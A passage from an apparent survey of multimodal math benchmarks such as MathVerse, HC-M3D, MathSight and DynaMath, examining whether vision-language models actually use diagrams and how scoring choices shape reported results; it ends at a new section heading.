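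The better way to present several pictures to a model differs between MV-MATH and VisioMath. Wang and colleagues found that every model they compared did better on MV-MATH when it received the pictures one after another than when it received them merged into a single image. On VisioMath, merging helped, raising Seed1.6-Thinking's score from 72.3% to 78.7%. The two results come from different models, but the layout of the questions may also explain why they conflict. MV-MATH places its pictures within the text, so merging them separates each picture from the sentence that refers to it. The answer options in VisioMath are diagrams without text, so merging them loses little and puts them side by side for comparison. Papers that report a score on either benchmark should therefore state how they presented the pictures.

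## One problem in six versions: MathVerse

In MathVerse, Zhang and colleagues presented every problem in six versions, which allows the kind of comparison that MV-MATH lacks. The versions share the same mathematics and reference answer but differ in whether the facts appear in the text, in the diagram or in both.

MathVerse contains 2,612 high-school problems, of which 1,746 are in plane geometry, 332 are in solid geometry and 534 are about functions. Each problem has six versions, for a total of 15,672 questions. Nearly all published results come from the testmini subset, which has 788 problems, or 4,728 questions.

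### The pilot experiment

Zhang and colleagues suspected that earlier benchmarks suffered from textual redundancy, meaning that the question text repeats what the diagram shows. For example, one GeoQA item states that line EF crosses AB at E and CD at F, which is visible in the diagram.

MathVerse took 40 questions each from GeoQA, MathVista and MMMU and deleted the redundant text. It tested three proprietary models (GPT-4V, Gemini and Qwen-VL) and three open-source ones on the shortened questions with their diagrams, and on the original questions with and without diagrams. Most models did much worse on the shortened questions than on the originals, and worse even than on the original text without diagrams.

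The pilot is small. One question out of 120 changes the score by 0.8 points, and the three sources contain very different pictures. The result also depends on the judgement that the deleted text was redundant. If a diagram shows a fact only vaguely, deleting the sentence that states it makes the question harder for people as well as models. MathVerse repeats the experiment with many more problems, explicit categories of text and a group of students for comparison.

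### Three kinds of question text

Zhang and colleagues sort the text of each problem, apart from the question itself, into three kinds.

- **Descriptive information** is what anyone can see in the diagram, such as which shapes it contains and where lines meet.
- **An implicit property** is a relation that takes a closer look, such as two lines being parallel, two triangles being congruent or a function being periodic.
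- **An essential condition** is a value that the solver needs and the original diagram does not show, such as a length, an angle or the equation of a function.

One MathVerse problem contains all three kinds of information. AB and CD are diameters of a circle with centre O (descriptive information), the chord DE is parallel to AB (implicit property), and the arc DE measures 50° (essential condition). The question asks for angle BOC, which is 115°.

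To solve it, a student notes that OD and OE are both radii, so triangle ODE has two equal angles of (180° − 50°) / 2 = 65°. Because DE is parallel to AB, the line OD meets AB at 65°. Angle BOC is then either 65° or its supplement, 115°. Only the diagram shows that D lies nearer to B than to A, which makes the angle 115°.

A fact's category depends on the original diagram as well as on the kind of fact it is. In a problem about a cylinder 10 cm high with a radius of 6 cm, the annotators treated the height as descriptive and the radius as essential, presumably because the diagram already gave the height.

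### The six versions

| Version | Text the model receives | Picture the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | AB and CD are diameters, DE is parallel to AB, arc DE is 50°. Find angle BOC. | Original diagram |
| Text-lite | DE is parallel to AB, arc DE is 50°. Find angle BOC. | Original diagram |
| Text-only | Same as text-dominant | None |
| Vision-intensive | Arc DE is 50°. Find angle BOC. | Original diagram |
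| Vision-dominant | DE is parallel to AB. Find angle BOC. | Diagram with 50° marked on it |
| Vision-only | An instruction to answer the question shown in the image | Diagram with 50° marked and the question printed on it |

The useful comparisons are between versions that differ in one respect.

| Comparison | What changes | What a fall in the score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant to text-lite | The descriptive information disappears from the text | The model was getting plain facts from the text rather than the diagram |
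| Text-dominant to text-only | The diagram disappears | The diagram was adding something to the full text |
| Text-lite to vision-intensive | The implicit property disappears from the text | The model has trouble seeing relations such as parallel lines |
| Text-lite to vision-dominant | The essential condition moves from the text to the diagram | The model has trouble reading values or matching them to the right part of the figure |
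| Vision-dominant to vision-only | The rest of the question moves into the image | The model has trouble with a question that it has to read from a picture |

The vision-dominant version restores the implicit property that the vision-intensive version removed, so comparing the two mixes two changes. The versions therefore don't form the steady progression from text to picture that their names suggest.

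### Redundancy written to order

Many of the problems, especially those from Geometry3K, originally had little redundant text. Zhang and colleagues explain in their *Supplementary Material* that annotators wrote some for these problems. One original question gave angle AGC as 60° and asked for angle BGE. For the text-dominant version, the annotators added that CE and AB are diameters of circle G and that angle AGD is a right angle.

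If the diagram showed every value, the annotators moved one from the diagram into the text. One such problem originally read "Find x to the nearest hundredth". Its text-dominant version adds that the triangle has a right angle and a 70° angle, and that x is the hypotenuse.

The drop in score from the text-dominant to the text-lite version therefore measures how much a model benefits from a description of the diagram, not how much redundancy there was in GeoQA or Geometry3K.

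The text-only version isn't always a complete problem, either. The triangle's text gives no length, so nobody can calculate x without the diagram. The circle problem has two possible answers without its diagram, unless the options exclude one. A model can still guess correctly in such cases, but a low text-only score doesn't necessarily mean it reasons poorly.

### What redundant text is worth

The table gives plain accuracy. Guessing at random on the multiple-choice questions, and leaving the free-form ones blank, would score 12.4%.

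| | Text-dominant | Text-lite | Text-only | Vision-intensive | Vision-dominant | Vision-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 71.2% | 70.9% | 41.7% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4V | 54.7% | 41.4% | 48.7% | 34.9% | 34.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 30.7% | 26.1% | 28.9% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 21.4% |
| Gemini-Pro | 26.3% | 23.5% | 27.3% | 23.0% | 22.3% | 22.2% |
| MAVIS-7B | 41.4% | 29.1% | 38.6% | 27.4% | 24.9% | 14.6% |

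Without the descriptive information, the students scored 0.3 points lower, so for them it really was redundant. GPT-4V scored 13.3 points lower, and MAVIS-7B, an open-source model trained on mathematical diagrams, 12.3 points lower. Without the diagram, the students scored 29.5 points lower, GPT-4V 6.0 and MAVIS-7B 2.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models rely more on the description than on the diagram.

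That conclusion needs a qualification, because the description and the diagram contain much of the same information. Removing either one does little harm if the model can use the other. Measuring the diagram's value also requires a score with neither the description nor the diagram. MathVerse has no such version for multimodal models, but Zhang and colleagues gave the text-lite questions to GPT-4 without the diagrams.

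| | With the diagram | Without the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Text with descriptive information | 54.7% (GPT-4V) | 48.7% (GPT-4V), 46.5% (GPT-4) |
| Text without descriptive information | 41.4% (GPT-4V) | 20.7% (GPT-4) |

The diagram adds 6.0 points with the full text and about 20.7 points with the shorter text, where it doubles the score. The comparison involves two models, but they scored within 2.2 points of each other on the text-only version, so most of the 20.7 points probably comes from the diagram. GPT-4V did use diagrams, but much less efficiently than it used a written description of the same facts.

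### How the step score works

The step score, which Zhang and colleagues call CoT evaluation, gives the partial credit mentioned earlier. It uses two judge models.

1. GPT-4 reads the model's reply, without the question or the diagram, and lists the key steps, including the final answer.
2. GPT-4V receives the steps along with the question, the diagram and the reference answer, and marks each step 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect).

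The score for a reply is then

Score = 0.7 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.3 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0)

Suppose a reply has four steps, three of them correct, and a wrong final answer. It scores 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.525, while plain accuracy would give it zero.

The formula can give a lower score to the reply with better reasoning. Zhang and colleagues print two replies by Qwen-VL-Max. In the first, the judge accepted two of six steps, but the final answer was correct, so the reply scored 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.3 = 0.53. In the second, the model had to find the inequality for a shaded region. It calculated the boundary line correctly but put the shading on the wrong side. Four of its six steps were correct, and it scored 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.47.

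The judge's marks in the first example are also doubtful. In the problem, CD = x + 5, and the reference answer is CD = 40, so x must be 35. The model found both values, but the judge marked both steps wrong because they followed from an equation that the model had written incorrectly. Accepting them would have raised the reply's score from 0.53 to 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 = 0.77.

A reply's length and style also affect its score. Under the judge's instructions, a reply that consists only of an answer gets the same mark for its steps as for the answer. A bare correct answer therefore earns the full 1.0, more than a correct answer with one flawed step, while a bare wrong answer earns nothing. A longer GPT-4V reply about where a function increases earned 0.175 for two of its eight steps, one announcing a method and the other warning that the values were estimates.

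Finally, the judge, GPT-4V, has to read the diagrams itself. It occasionally misread function graphs, so annotators wrote descriptions of all 534 for it. One of the five descriptions that Zhang and colleagues print contains an error, putting the lowest point of y = (x − 2)² − 4 at (2, 4) instead of (2, −4). For the geometry problems, the judge had the diagram and the reference answer but no description.

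### Do models do better without the diagram?

The best-known finding about MathVerse is that some models do better without the diagram. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues report gains of 5.1 points for Qwen-VL-Max and 5.6 for the open-source InternLM-XComposer2. They describe these as gains in accuracy in their summary, but they are gains in the step score. Plain accuracy, listed in the same table, fell for both models.

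The published version has the same accuracies for the models below but different step scores. Each cell gives the text-dominant score, then the text-only score.

| Model | Step score, preprint | Step score, published version | Accuracy, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 42.8 → 47.9 (+5.1) | 45.4 → 46.1 (+0.7) | 30.7 → 28.9 (−1.8) |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 36.9 → 42.5 (+5.6) | 35.8 → 39.0 (+3.2) | 22.3 → 16.5 (−5.8) |
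| SPHINX-MoE | 33.3 → 40.7 (+7.4) | 36.8 → 35.6 (−1.2) | 22.2 → 18.3 (−3.9) |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.8 → 44.5 (+4.7) | 41.6 → 43.7 (+2.1) | 26.3 → 27.3 (+1.0) |
| GPT-4V | 63.1 → 60.3 (−2.8) | 64.6 → 58.9 (−5.7) | 54.7 → 48.7 (−6.0) |

The formula shows where Qwen-VL-Max's gain came from. If the judge's marks for final answers agree with the accuracy figures, the preprint scores break down as follows:

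- With the diagram: 0.7 × 48.0 + 0.3 × 30.7 = 42.8
- Without the diagram: 0.7 × 56.0 + 0.3 × 28.9 = 47.9

The share of steps judged correct rose from 48% to 56%, while the share of correct answers fell slightly. By the same calculation, InternLM-XComposer2's share of steps judged correct rose from 43% to 54%, while its share of correct answers fell by 5.8 points.

Better reasoning is one possible explanation, but a simpler one is that a model given a diagram usually describes it, and the judge marks every misreading as a wrong step. Without a diagram there is nothing to misread. The error analysis of GPT-4V fits this explanation. Misperception accounted for about a third of its errors on the text-dominant version and none on the text-only version. Among its correct answers, 30% had some faulty reasoning when the diagram was present, compared with 11% when it was absent.

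The step scores also changed considerably between the two versions of the paper, although the accuracies did not. GPT-4V's step score on the vision-only questions dropped from 50.3 to 43.9, a larger change than the gains that made the finding famous. Qwen-VL-Max's gain nearly disappeared in the published version. The paper doesn't explain the changes, but scoring by a judge model evidently adds considerable uncertainty.

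The accuracy results are more modest. Of the 15 multimodal models in the published accuracy table, ten did worse without the diagram and five did better. Without it, Qwen-VL-Max solved 14 fewer of the 788 problems, a fall of 1.8 points, and Gemini-Pro solved 8 more, so the diagram made hardly any difference to these two. That small difference is still a poor result for models meant to use pictures, but it is not evidence that the pictures harmed them.

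Only one model gained more than 5 points in accuracy without the diagram. Math-LLaVA, an open-source model trained on mathematics questions with pictures, rose from 21.2% to 35.7%. *Guided Verifier* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later reported the reverse, with 49.0% with the diagram and 31.5% without it. Its scores for Math-LLaVA are also much higher overall, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed, and the original 14.5-point gain may be a result of the 2024 set-up.

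### Moving the facts into the picture

Three of the versions test how well a model gets its facts from the picture. In the vision-intensive version, the model has to notice the implicit property in the picture. Zhang and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from the text-lite version as negligible for most models and conclude that models perceive such properties fairly well. Their table supports this for Gemini-Pro, which lost 0.5 points, and less clearly for Qwen-VL-Max, which lost 2.0. GPT-4V lost 6.5 points, from 41.4% to 34.9%.

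A small drop in score from the text-lite version to the vision-intensive one may mean only that the annotators had little to remove. The average question goes from 22.0 words to 18.8. Since even a short phrase like "chord DE parallel AB" has four words, many problems probably have no implicit property to remove, which would make their two versions identical.

The students lost 9.5 points on this version, more than any of the four models in the table. One reason may be that a diagram can't establish some of these properties. DE and AB may look parallel, but without a mark or statement to confirm it, the solver has to assume that they are. The gap may also partly reflect who answered which questions, because each of the ten students saw only one version to keep them from carrying information between versions.

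The vision-dominant version moves the values into the diagram. Compared with text-lite, GPT-4V lost 7.0 points, MAVIS-7B 4.2, Qwen-VL-Max 2.0, Gemini-Pro 1.2 and the students 2.6. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues report drops of 5.8 points for GPT-4V and 3.9 for InternLM-XComposer2, but these are again step scores. InternLM-XComposer2's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues interpret these results as showing that models read relations fairly well but values badly. GPT-4V doesn't fit this pattern, because its score fell almost as much when the implicit property was removed (6.5 points) as when it had to read the values from the diagram (7.0 points). The students had much more trouble with the missing property than with the relocated values.

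Every model in the table scored lowest on the vision-only version. Compared with text-lite, GPT-4V lost 9.8 points, Qwen-VL-Max 4.7 and Gemini-Pro 1.3, while MAVIS-7B's score halved to 14.6%, close to chance. Part of this loss comes from reading the values in the diagram, which the vision-dominant version also requires. The further drop from vision-dominant to vision-only comes from reading the question from the image as well. This drop was 2.8 points for GPT-4V and 10.3 for MAVIS-7B. MAVIS-7B evidently could do some geometry when the values were in the diagram, but mostly failed when the question was in the image too.

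### Models since 2024

Accuracy has largely replaced the step score. EvalScope, an open-source toolkit for testing models, scores MathVerse by the final answer and reports each version separately. Newer results should therefore be compared with the 2024 accuracy figures. GPT-4V averaged 39.4% in accuracy over the five versions with pictures but 54.4 in the preprint's step score. A newer model with 50% accuracy is more accurate than GPT-4V, but would seem worse if compared with GPT-4V's step score.

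Sun and colleagues tested 15 models and systems on all six versions. The table shows three proprietary models from 2024 and 2025 and the 8-billion-parameter open model that Sun and colleagues used as their starting point.

| | Text-dominant | Text-lite | Text-only | Vision-intensive | Vision-dominant | Vision-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 52.9% | 54.7% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 36.9% |
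| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.2% | 55.3% | 57.0% | 50.8% | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.9% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 50.4% | 52.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3 8B (base model) | 58.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 45.1% | 44.4% | 37.7% |

Removing the diagram lowered the scores of 14 of the 15 models. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gained 0.9 points, or seven problems. This newer group therefore provides almost no evidence that models do better without the diagram.

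The dependence on redundant text has lasted longer. Without the descriptive information, the three proprietary models each lost between 8 and 14 points, more than they lost without the diagram. The base model instead lost more without the diagram (11.3 points) than without the description (9.8 points).

The vision-only scores are harder to interpret. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 52.5% on the vision-dominant questions but 18.5% on the vision-only ones, where LLaVA-v1.5-13B, a much weaker model from 2023, scored 19.5%. Both versions contain the same diagram with the same values, so poor diagram reading can't explain Claude's drop. It must come from how Claude handled a question printed in the image, or from how Sun and colleagues presented the image and collected the answer. They don't discuss the drop. GPT-4o lost 10.0 points on MathVerse when the question moved into the image, but only 4.3 on MMMU-Pro,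 so the size of this effect depends heavily on the set-up.

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on training models to reason from images, reports a similar gap. One of its models scored 68.1% on text-dominant questions and about 59% on both the vision-intensive and vision-dominant ones, but only 39.2% on vision-only. A weaker model in the same comparison, however, scored higher on the vision-only questions (36.0%) than on the vision-dominant ones (33.1%).

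Comparing scores across the versions can also show what kind of improvement a training method brings. Sun and colleagues trained their base model with the help of a second model that checks each reasoning step. The average over the five versions with pictures rose from 46.8% to 51.1%, with gains of 3.9 to 4.3 points on the three vision versions. The largest gain, 6.4 points, was on the text-only version, so much of the improvement is probably in general reasoning rather than visual reasoning.

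An average over the five versions would hide this. The average also varies between papers for what seems to be the same model. *VAPOR* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while Sun and colleagues report 46.8% for their base model. This gap of almost 16 points is larger than most of the differences between versions discussed here, so comparisons between versions are meaningful only within one paper.

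The newest models score far higher on the vision-only version than models did in 2025. The model directory LLM Reference lists 89.7% for ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro, as of October 2026. The students scored 66.7%, although they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model at this level can clearly read a problem and its diagram from a single image. Its text-dominant and text-lite scores would be needed to tell whether it still gains from a written description, but there is little room for a gain. A model with 90% on text-lite can gain at most 10 points from the extra text, whereas GPT-4V gained 13.3.

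## Removing, swapping and redrawing the picture: HC-M3D, MathSight and DynaMath

MathVerse moves facts between the text and the diagram while keeping the answer fixed. Other researchers remove the picture, swap it for one from another question, redraw it, or alter it so that a different answer becomes correct. A model that relies on the picture should do worse when the picture is missing or wrong, do about as well when it is redrawn, and change its answer when the altered picture requires a new one.

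### Training with the wrong pictures

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visual Modality in Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, studied four open-source models trained for mathematics: G-LLaVA, Math-LLaVA, MAVIS and MultiMath. They rebuilt them from the same 7-billion-parameter language model and image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. The rebuilt models differed mainly in their training questions.

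The models first learned to connect pictures with descriptions, then to answer general questions about pictures, and finally to answer mathematics questions. Liu and colleagues ran the mathematics stage in three ways: with the correct pictures, with the pictures shuffled so that each question had the wrong one, and with no pictures. The table gives the average score on GeoQA, MathVerse, MathVista, WeMath (1,740 questions with pictures) and a 304-question subset of MATH-Vision.

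| Model | Trained with correct pictures | Trained with shuffled pictures | Trained without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-LLaVA | 35.2% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| Math-LLaVA | 36.1% | 32.5% | 32.7% |
| MAVIS | 37.1% | 34.7% | 34.2% |
| MultiMath | 40.1% | 37.2% | 36.4% |

No model lost more than 3.7 points, and G-LLaVA lost almost nothing. Liu and colleagues conclude that the mathematics stage teaches models to answer questions mostly from the text and adds little skill with pictures.

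Some individual losses were larger than the averages. On MathVista, shuffling the training pictures lowered Math-LLaVA's score by 10.9 points and MultiMath's by 9.5. On GeoQA, where the text gives much of the information, two of the models improved slightly or stayed level under both changes. On MATH-Vision, every version of every model scored between 6.9% and 10.2%, about the level of guessing, so the scores had little room to fall.

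The experiment also doesn't show how much the finished models use pictures, because they had already learned to answer general questions with the correct pictures in an earlier training stage. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the pictures for LLaVA-1.5, a general model with no mathematics stage, its score on everyday picture questions fell from 79.2% to 46.2%. Part of this contrast probably comes from changing the pictures at a different training stage, though Liu and colleagues attribute it to a difference between mathematics and general tasks.

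Withholding the pictures during the test is a more direct check. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o.

| GPT-4o | GeoQA | MathVerse | MathVista | MATH-Vision | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pictures | 57.7% | 25.4% | 30.7% | 10.5% | 33.9% |
| With pictures | 58.9% | 46.8% | 53.1% | 15.5% | 68.3% |

The pictures doubled GPT-4o's score on WeMath and added more than 20 points on MathVerse and MathVista, but they added 1.2 points, or nine questions, on GeoQA. GPT-4o therefore used the pictures, and how much they helped depended mainly on the benchmark.

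### HC-M3D: a new picture and a new answer

Liu and colleagues then built HC-M3D, a set of 1,851 multiple-choice questions, mostly in plane geometry. Nearly half come from GeoQA, about 15% from MathVista and the rest from a Chinese education website. Annotators checked whether each question needed its picture and rewrote those that did not.

In one original question, the bisectors of angles B and C in a triangle meet at O, angle A is 110°, and the solver must find angle BOC. The solver can sketch the triangle from the text alone and get the answer, 90° + 110°/2 = 145°. The annotators deleted the 110° from the text, so the solver has to find it in the picture.

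For 429 questions, the annotators also drew a second picture that looks much like the original but changes the correct answer. In one pair, moving point A to another place on a circle changes the answer from option D to option A. If a new picture alone was not enough to change the answer, the annotators could also change the options, so the wording is not identical in every pair.

A model that ignores the picture gives the same reply to both questions in a pair and gets at most one right. The table shows five of the nine models tested. Its last row assumes four options per question.

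| Model | All questions | Paired questions | Both in a pair correct | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (largest version) | 51.8% | 48.3% | 20.3% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 45.8% | 19.1% | 42.0% |
| InternVL2 (76B) | 47.4% | 45.5% | 19.4% | 40.8% |
| MultiMath | 49.2% | 44.8% | 16.6% | 56.9% |
| Math-LLaVA | 39.6% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 75.3% |
| Blind guessing | 25% | 25% | 6% | 25% |

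GPT-4o's percentages correspond to 82 pairs with both answers right, 229 with one right and 118 with neither. When it answered correctly for one picture in a pair, it did so for the other only 42% of the time, slightly below its 45.8% accuracy on the paired questions overall. A solver that understood the geometry and could read the diagram would usually get both or neither. About half of GPT-4o's correct answers to ordinary questions of this kind may therefore depend on which drawing the question included.

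*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model can ignore pictures and still do almost as well on the usual training objective, because the question alone often indicates what the picture probably shows. Such a model answers as if it had been shown the most likely picture, so on HC-M3D it would get the typical drawing right and the altered one wrong.

Memory could produce the same pattern, because many of the original questions were already public and the altered pictures were new. Separate scores for original and altered pictures would help show how much memory contributes, but the results combine them.

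Training with the correct pictures affects scores on HC-M3D more than on the older benchmarks. MultiMath scored 49.2% after training with the correct pictures, 42.3% with shuffled ones and 42.8% with none. G-LLaVA scored 45.4%, 41.2% and 40.8% under the same three conditions, although its average on the five older benchmarks barely changed.

Liu and colleagues suspected that the image encoder was the problem and tried adding others. With three encoders, G-LLaVA's score on everyday picture questions rose from 77.0% to 80.0%, but its score on HC-M3D's diagram questions fell from 45.4% to 39.4%.

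### MathSight: the same problem with three pictures or none

*MathSight* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) moves the question to university mathematics. The team selected 661 problems with pictures from a company's unpublished documents, and 82% of them are in calculus. Five graduate students redrew every figure by hand and photographed the drawings. The team also printed the original figures and photographed the printouts. Each problem therefore has an original, a hand-drawn and a photographed figure, all with the same text.

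Wang and colleagues tested 14 models or model settings on the three versions. They also tested two Qwen models without pictures and text-only language models from the same two families.

| Model | Original figure | Hand-drawn | Photographed | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.39% | 41.50% | 40.85% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.85% | 38.73% | 39.33% | 50.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.07% | 38.73% | 40.85% | – |
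| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.74% | 36.61% | 36.61% | 61.72% |
| Qwen3-235B, text-only model | – | – | – | 24.05% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, text-only model | – | – | – | 24.66% |

Qwen3-VL solved 334 problems without the pictures and 270 with the originals. Wang and colleagues point out that its picture-free score is also higher than GPT-5's 45.39%, but GPT-5 was tested with the original figures, and the paper gives no picture-free result for it. The fair comparison is with the original figures for both models, where GPT-5 leads by 4.5 points, or 30 problems.

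Two other results in the table make it hard to accept Wang and colleagues' view that the 9.7-point rise is a sign that models treat pictures as noise. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has only 3 billion parameters, scored 61.72% without pictures, 16 points above GPT-5 with them. The text-only Qwen3 model scored less than half as much as Qwen3-VL did without pictures, though both received the same text. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-VL gained useful habits from training on pictures. That could explain some of the gap between the two large models, but it hardly explains why Qwen2.5-VL-3B outdid every larger model.

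A fault in the picture-free runs would explain both oddities. For instance, the judge model that marked the replies may have treated incomplete answers differently in those runs. The 50.53% is therefore weak evidence that pictures harm a model, at least until someone repeats the test with a different judge and more model families. By contrast, GPT-4o did better with pictures on all five benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, and 14 of the 15 newer models in the MathVerse comparison lost accuracy without the diagram.

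### What redrawing can show

Switching among the three kinds of figure made little difference. Across the three versions of each problem, GPT-5 was either always right or always wrong on 82% of the problems, and Qwen3-VL on just under 82%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models "read" the problems but do not "see" them.

But a model that read every figure perfectly would be just as consistent, because redrawing a figure does not change what it shows. The missing 18% also has to be compared with how often models change their answers when they repeat the same question. Croteau and Heffernan's *Seeing Is Solving* ran six models three times each on 376 middle-school questions with unchanged figures. Depending on the model, 15% to 21% of the questions got a mixture of right and wrong answers. The models and questions differ from those in MathSight, but the variation is about the same size,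 so redrawing the figures may have had no effect.

Twelve of the 14 models and settings did slightly better with photographed figures than with the originals. MathSight photographed only the figure, cropped it and supplied the question as text, so this result does not show that phone photos of homework are easy to read. *MathReal* (2025) put the whole question in the photo and included poor image quality, tilted views and irrelevant content. Models had much more trouble with these photos.

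### DynaMath: ten variants of one question

DynaMath (2024) tests whether a model can solve a type of question reliably. It has 501 seed questions, each written as a short computer program. Running the program with different values produces a new version of the question, with its own text, picture and correct answer. For example, a program might draw a line through two marked points and ask for its slope, then choose new points, redraw the line and recalculate the slope. The standard test uses ten variants per seed, which makes 5,010 questions. Wang and colleagues count 4,700 that include a picture.

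DynaMath has two scores:

- **Average accuracy** = correct answers / 5,010
- **Worst-case accuracy** = seeds with all ten variants correct / 501

Three imaginary models, each with an average accuracy of 70%, show what the second score adds.

| Model | How it answers | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always solves 70% of the seeds and never solves the rest | 70% | 70% |
| B | Always solves half of the seeds and gets four variants in ten right on the others | 70% | 50% |
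| C | Has a 70% chance on every variant, independently | 70% | about 3% (0.7¹⁰) |

An ordinary benchmark, with one version of each question, would give all three models about 70%, but a user who needs a slope read correctly every time would be much better off with model A. DynaMath tested 14 models and found that their worst-case accuracy was well below their average accuracy, so a good part of the average came from seed questions that the models could solve only sometimes.

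The gap can arise because a model is sensitive to the particular numbers or picture, or because it is inconsistent even when they stay the same. Inconsistency alone can have a large effect. Croteau and Heffernan's figures imply that OpenAI's o4-mini was right in 57.6% of its attempts but answered only 47.1% of the questions correctly in all three, although the questions and pictures never changed. Ten attempts would widen this difference further. Isolating sensitivity to the picture takes a second measurement, in which the model answers one variant ten times.

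Papers that report only one DynaMath score omit this information. *H-OPD*, for example, lists 54.2%, 65.3% and 67.7% for the Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. If these are averages, the 8-billion-parameter model's worst-case accuracy could be anything from zero to 67.7%.

### Four explanations for success without the picture

When a model answers correctly without the picture, there are four common explanations. Each predicts a different result when researchers change the test.

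| Explanation | Change that tests it | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains everything needed | Use only questions whose text lacks an essential fact | Picture-free success nearly disappears |
| The model remembers the question | Change the numbers, or use unpublished questions | The score falls on the new questions |
| The model guesses from the options | Remove or shuffle the options | The score falls |
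| The picture distracts the model | Give the same questions with and without their pictures | The score rises when the picture is gone |

Croteau and Heffernan classified 541 middle-school questions according to whether the text alone determines the answer. It does in 148 (27%), though the figure is still helpful in 122 of those. The figure is essential in 376 questions. A second rater independently labelled 153 questions and agreed with the first 88% of the time on whether the figure was essential.

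On these 376 questions, the six models answered between 34.0% and 57.7% correctly with the figures, counting a question as solved if at least two of three attempts were right. Without the figures, only 0.9% to 2.7% of attempts were correct, so models almost never succeeded without the picture once the text no longer gave the answer away. They declined to answer in at least 95% of these attempts. The prompt made declining easy by asking them to mark each question as solvable or not. Asadi and colleagues did not ask for this, and the models they tested mostly described pictures that were not there.

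The success rate is also low because Croteau and Heffernan reviewed every question that a model had solved without its figure, and removed six that could be solved from the text alone.

The six models rarely attempted an answer without the figure, but 101 of their 198 attempts were right. Croteau and Heffernan call these correct answers "lucky-correct", but 51% seems too high for luck unless most of the questions had only two plausible answers. The models may have made a natural assumption about the missing figure, or remembered the questions, which come from a widely available curriculum.

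How much the text reveals about the answer also varies by subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* compared accuracy with and without pictures in ten domains, and the gain from the picture ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

A model may answer correctly because it remembers the question. DynaMath changes the numbers in its seed questions, so a remembered answer won't work for most variants. A model could still learn the 501 question types if its developers trained it on questions generated from the same programs. MathSight draws its questions from unpublished documents, so memory is unlikely to explain Qwen3-VL's high score without pictures.

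Asadi and colleagues found that models without the pictures did significantly better when the prompt named the benchmark. The name adds no information about the picture, so the models must have learned something about the benchmark in training, which could be particular answers or only the usual style of its questions. The two are hard to separate, and knowing the style alone can raise scores a great deal. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 points on questions it had not seen.

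**The model guesses from the options.** Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and counted how often a model was right both before and after. On the multiple-choice questions in MathVista, MultiMath scored 55.0% with the options in their original order and was right both times on 44.4% of them. On GeoQA it scored 74.4% but was right both times on only 7.1%.

The GeoQA result is too low to come from random guessing. A model that guessed at random after the shuffle would still be right on a quarter of the questions it had first answered correctly, or 18.6% of the total. A model that chose the same letter after the shuffle as before would score lower, as MultiMath did, but a scoring error could have the same effect. Liu and colleagues note that such low figures may point to problems in the dataset.

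Shuffling the answer options detects a model that prefers certain letters, but not one that rules out implausible values, because those values remain implausible in any order. Only a free-form version of the question prevents this elimination.

**The picture distracts the model.** MathSight is the main evidence for this explanation, with the doubts described above. A test with an unrelated picture would help to settle it. If any picture lowers the score, the model has trouble with pictures in general, but if only the correct picture does, the model is probably misreading it.

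Models misread diagrams often enough to make this plausible. In *Math Blind*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues ask whether models fail on diagrams because they cannot interpret them. According to Croteau and Heffernan's description of this line of work, general models scored close to zero at locating fine details in mathematical diagrams and fell back on the text. A wrong reading of a diagram can then override a correct fact in the question.

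### Looking at the picture and then reasoning in words

These experiments treat a model as either using the picture or ignoring it, but a model can also use the picture at first and lose track of it later. Raghu and Pandev (2026) measured this in three open models that write long chains of thought in *Don't Blink*. They took 300 questions each from MathVista, MMMU-Pro and HallusionBench, a set with deliberately misleading pictures, and marked the region of each picture that contained the necessary information. They then measured how much of the models' attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, went to the marked region as the reply grew longer.

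Attention to the region fell by 53–91% from the start of the reasoning to the end of the answer in every combination of model and benchmark. On MathVista, attention to the picture started higher in wrong replies than in correct ones, then fell below the level in correct replies partway through the reasoning.

Less attention to the picture is not always a fault, because once a model has read that a side is 32 long and an angle is 54°, it can finish the calculation without the diagram. Raghu and Pandev found that confident answers with little attention to the picture were riskier on tasks that require repeated checks against it, and harmless on symbolic ones. Attention weights are also an indirect measure of how much a model uses the picture, because it may already have copied the relevant facts into its written reasoning. Changing the picture partway through a reply and checking whether the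 answer changes would be a stronger test of when the model stops using it.

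## How a reply becomes a point: extraction, guessing and prompts

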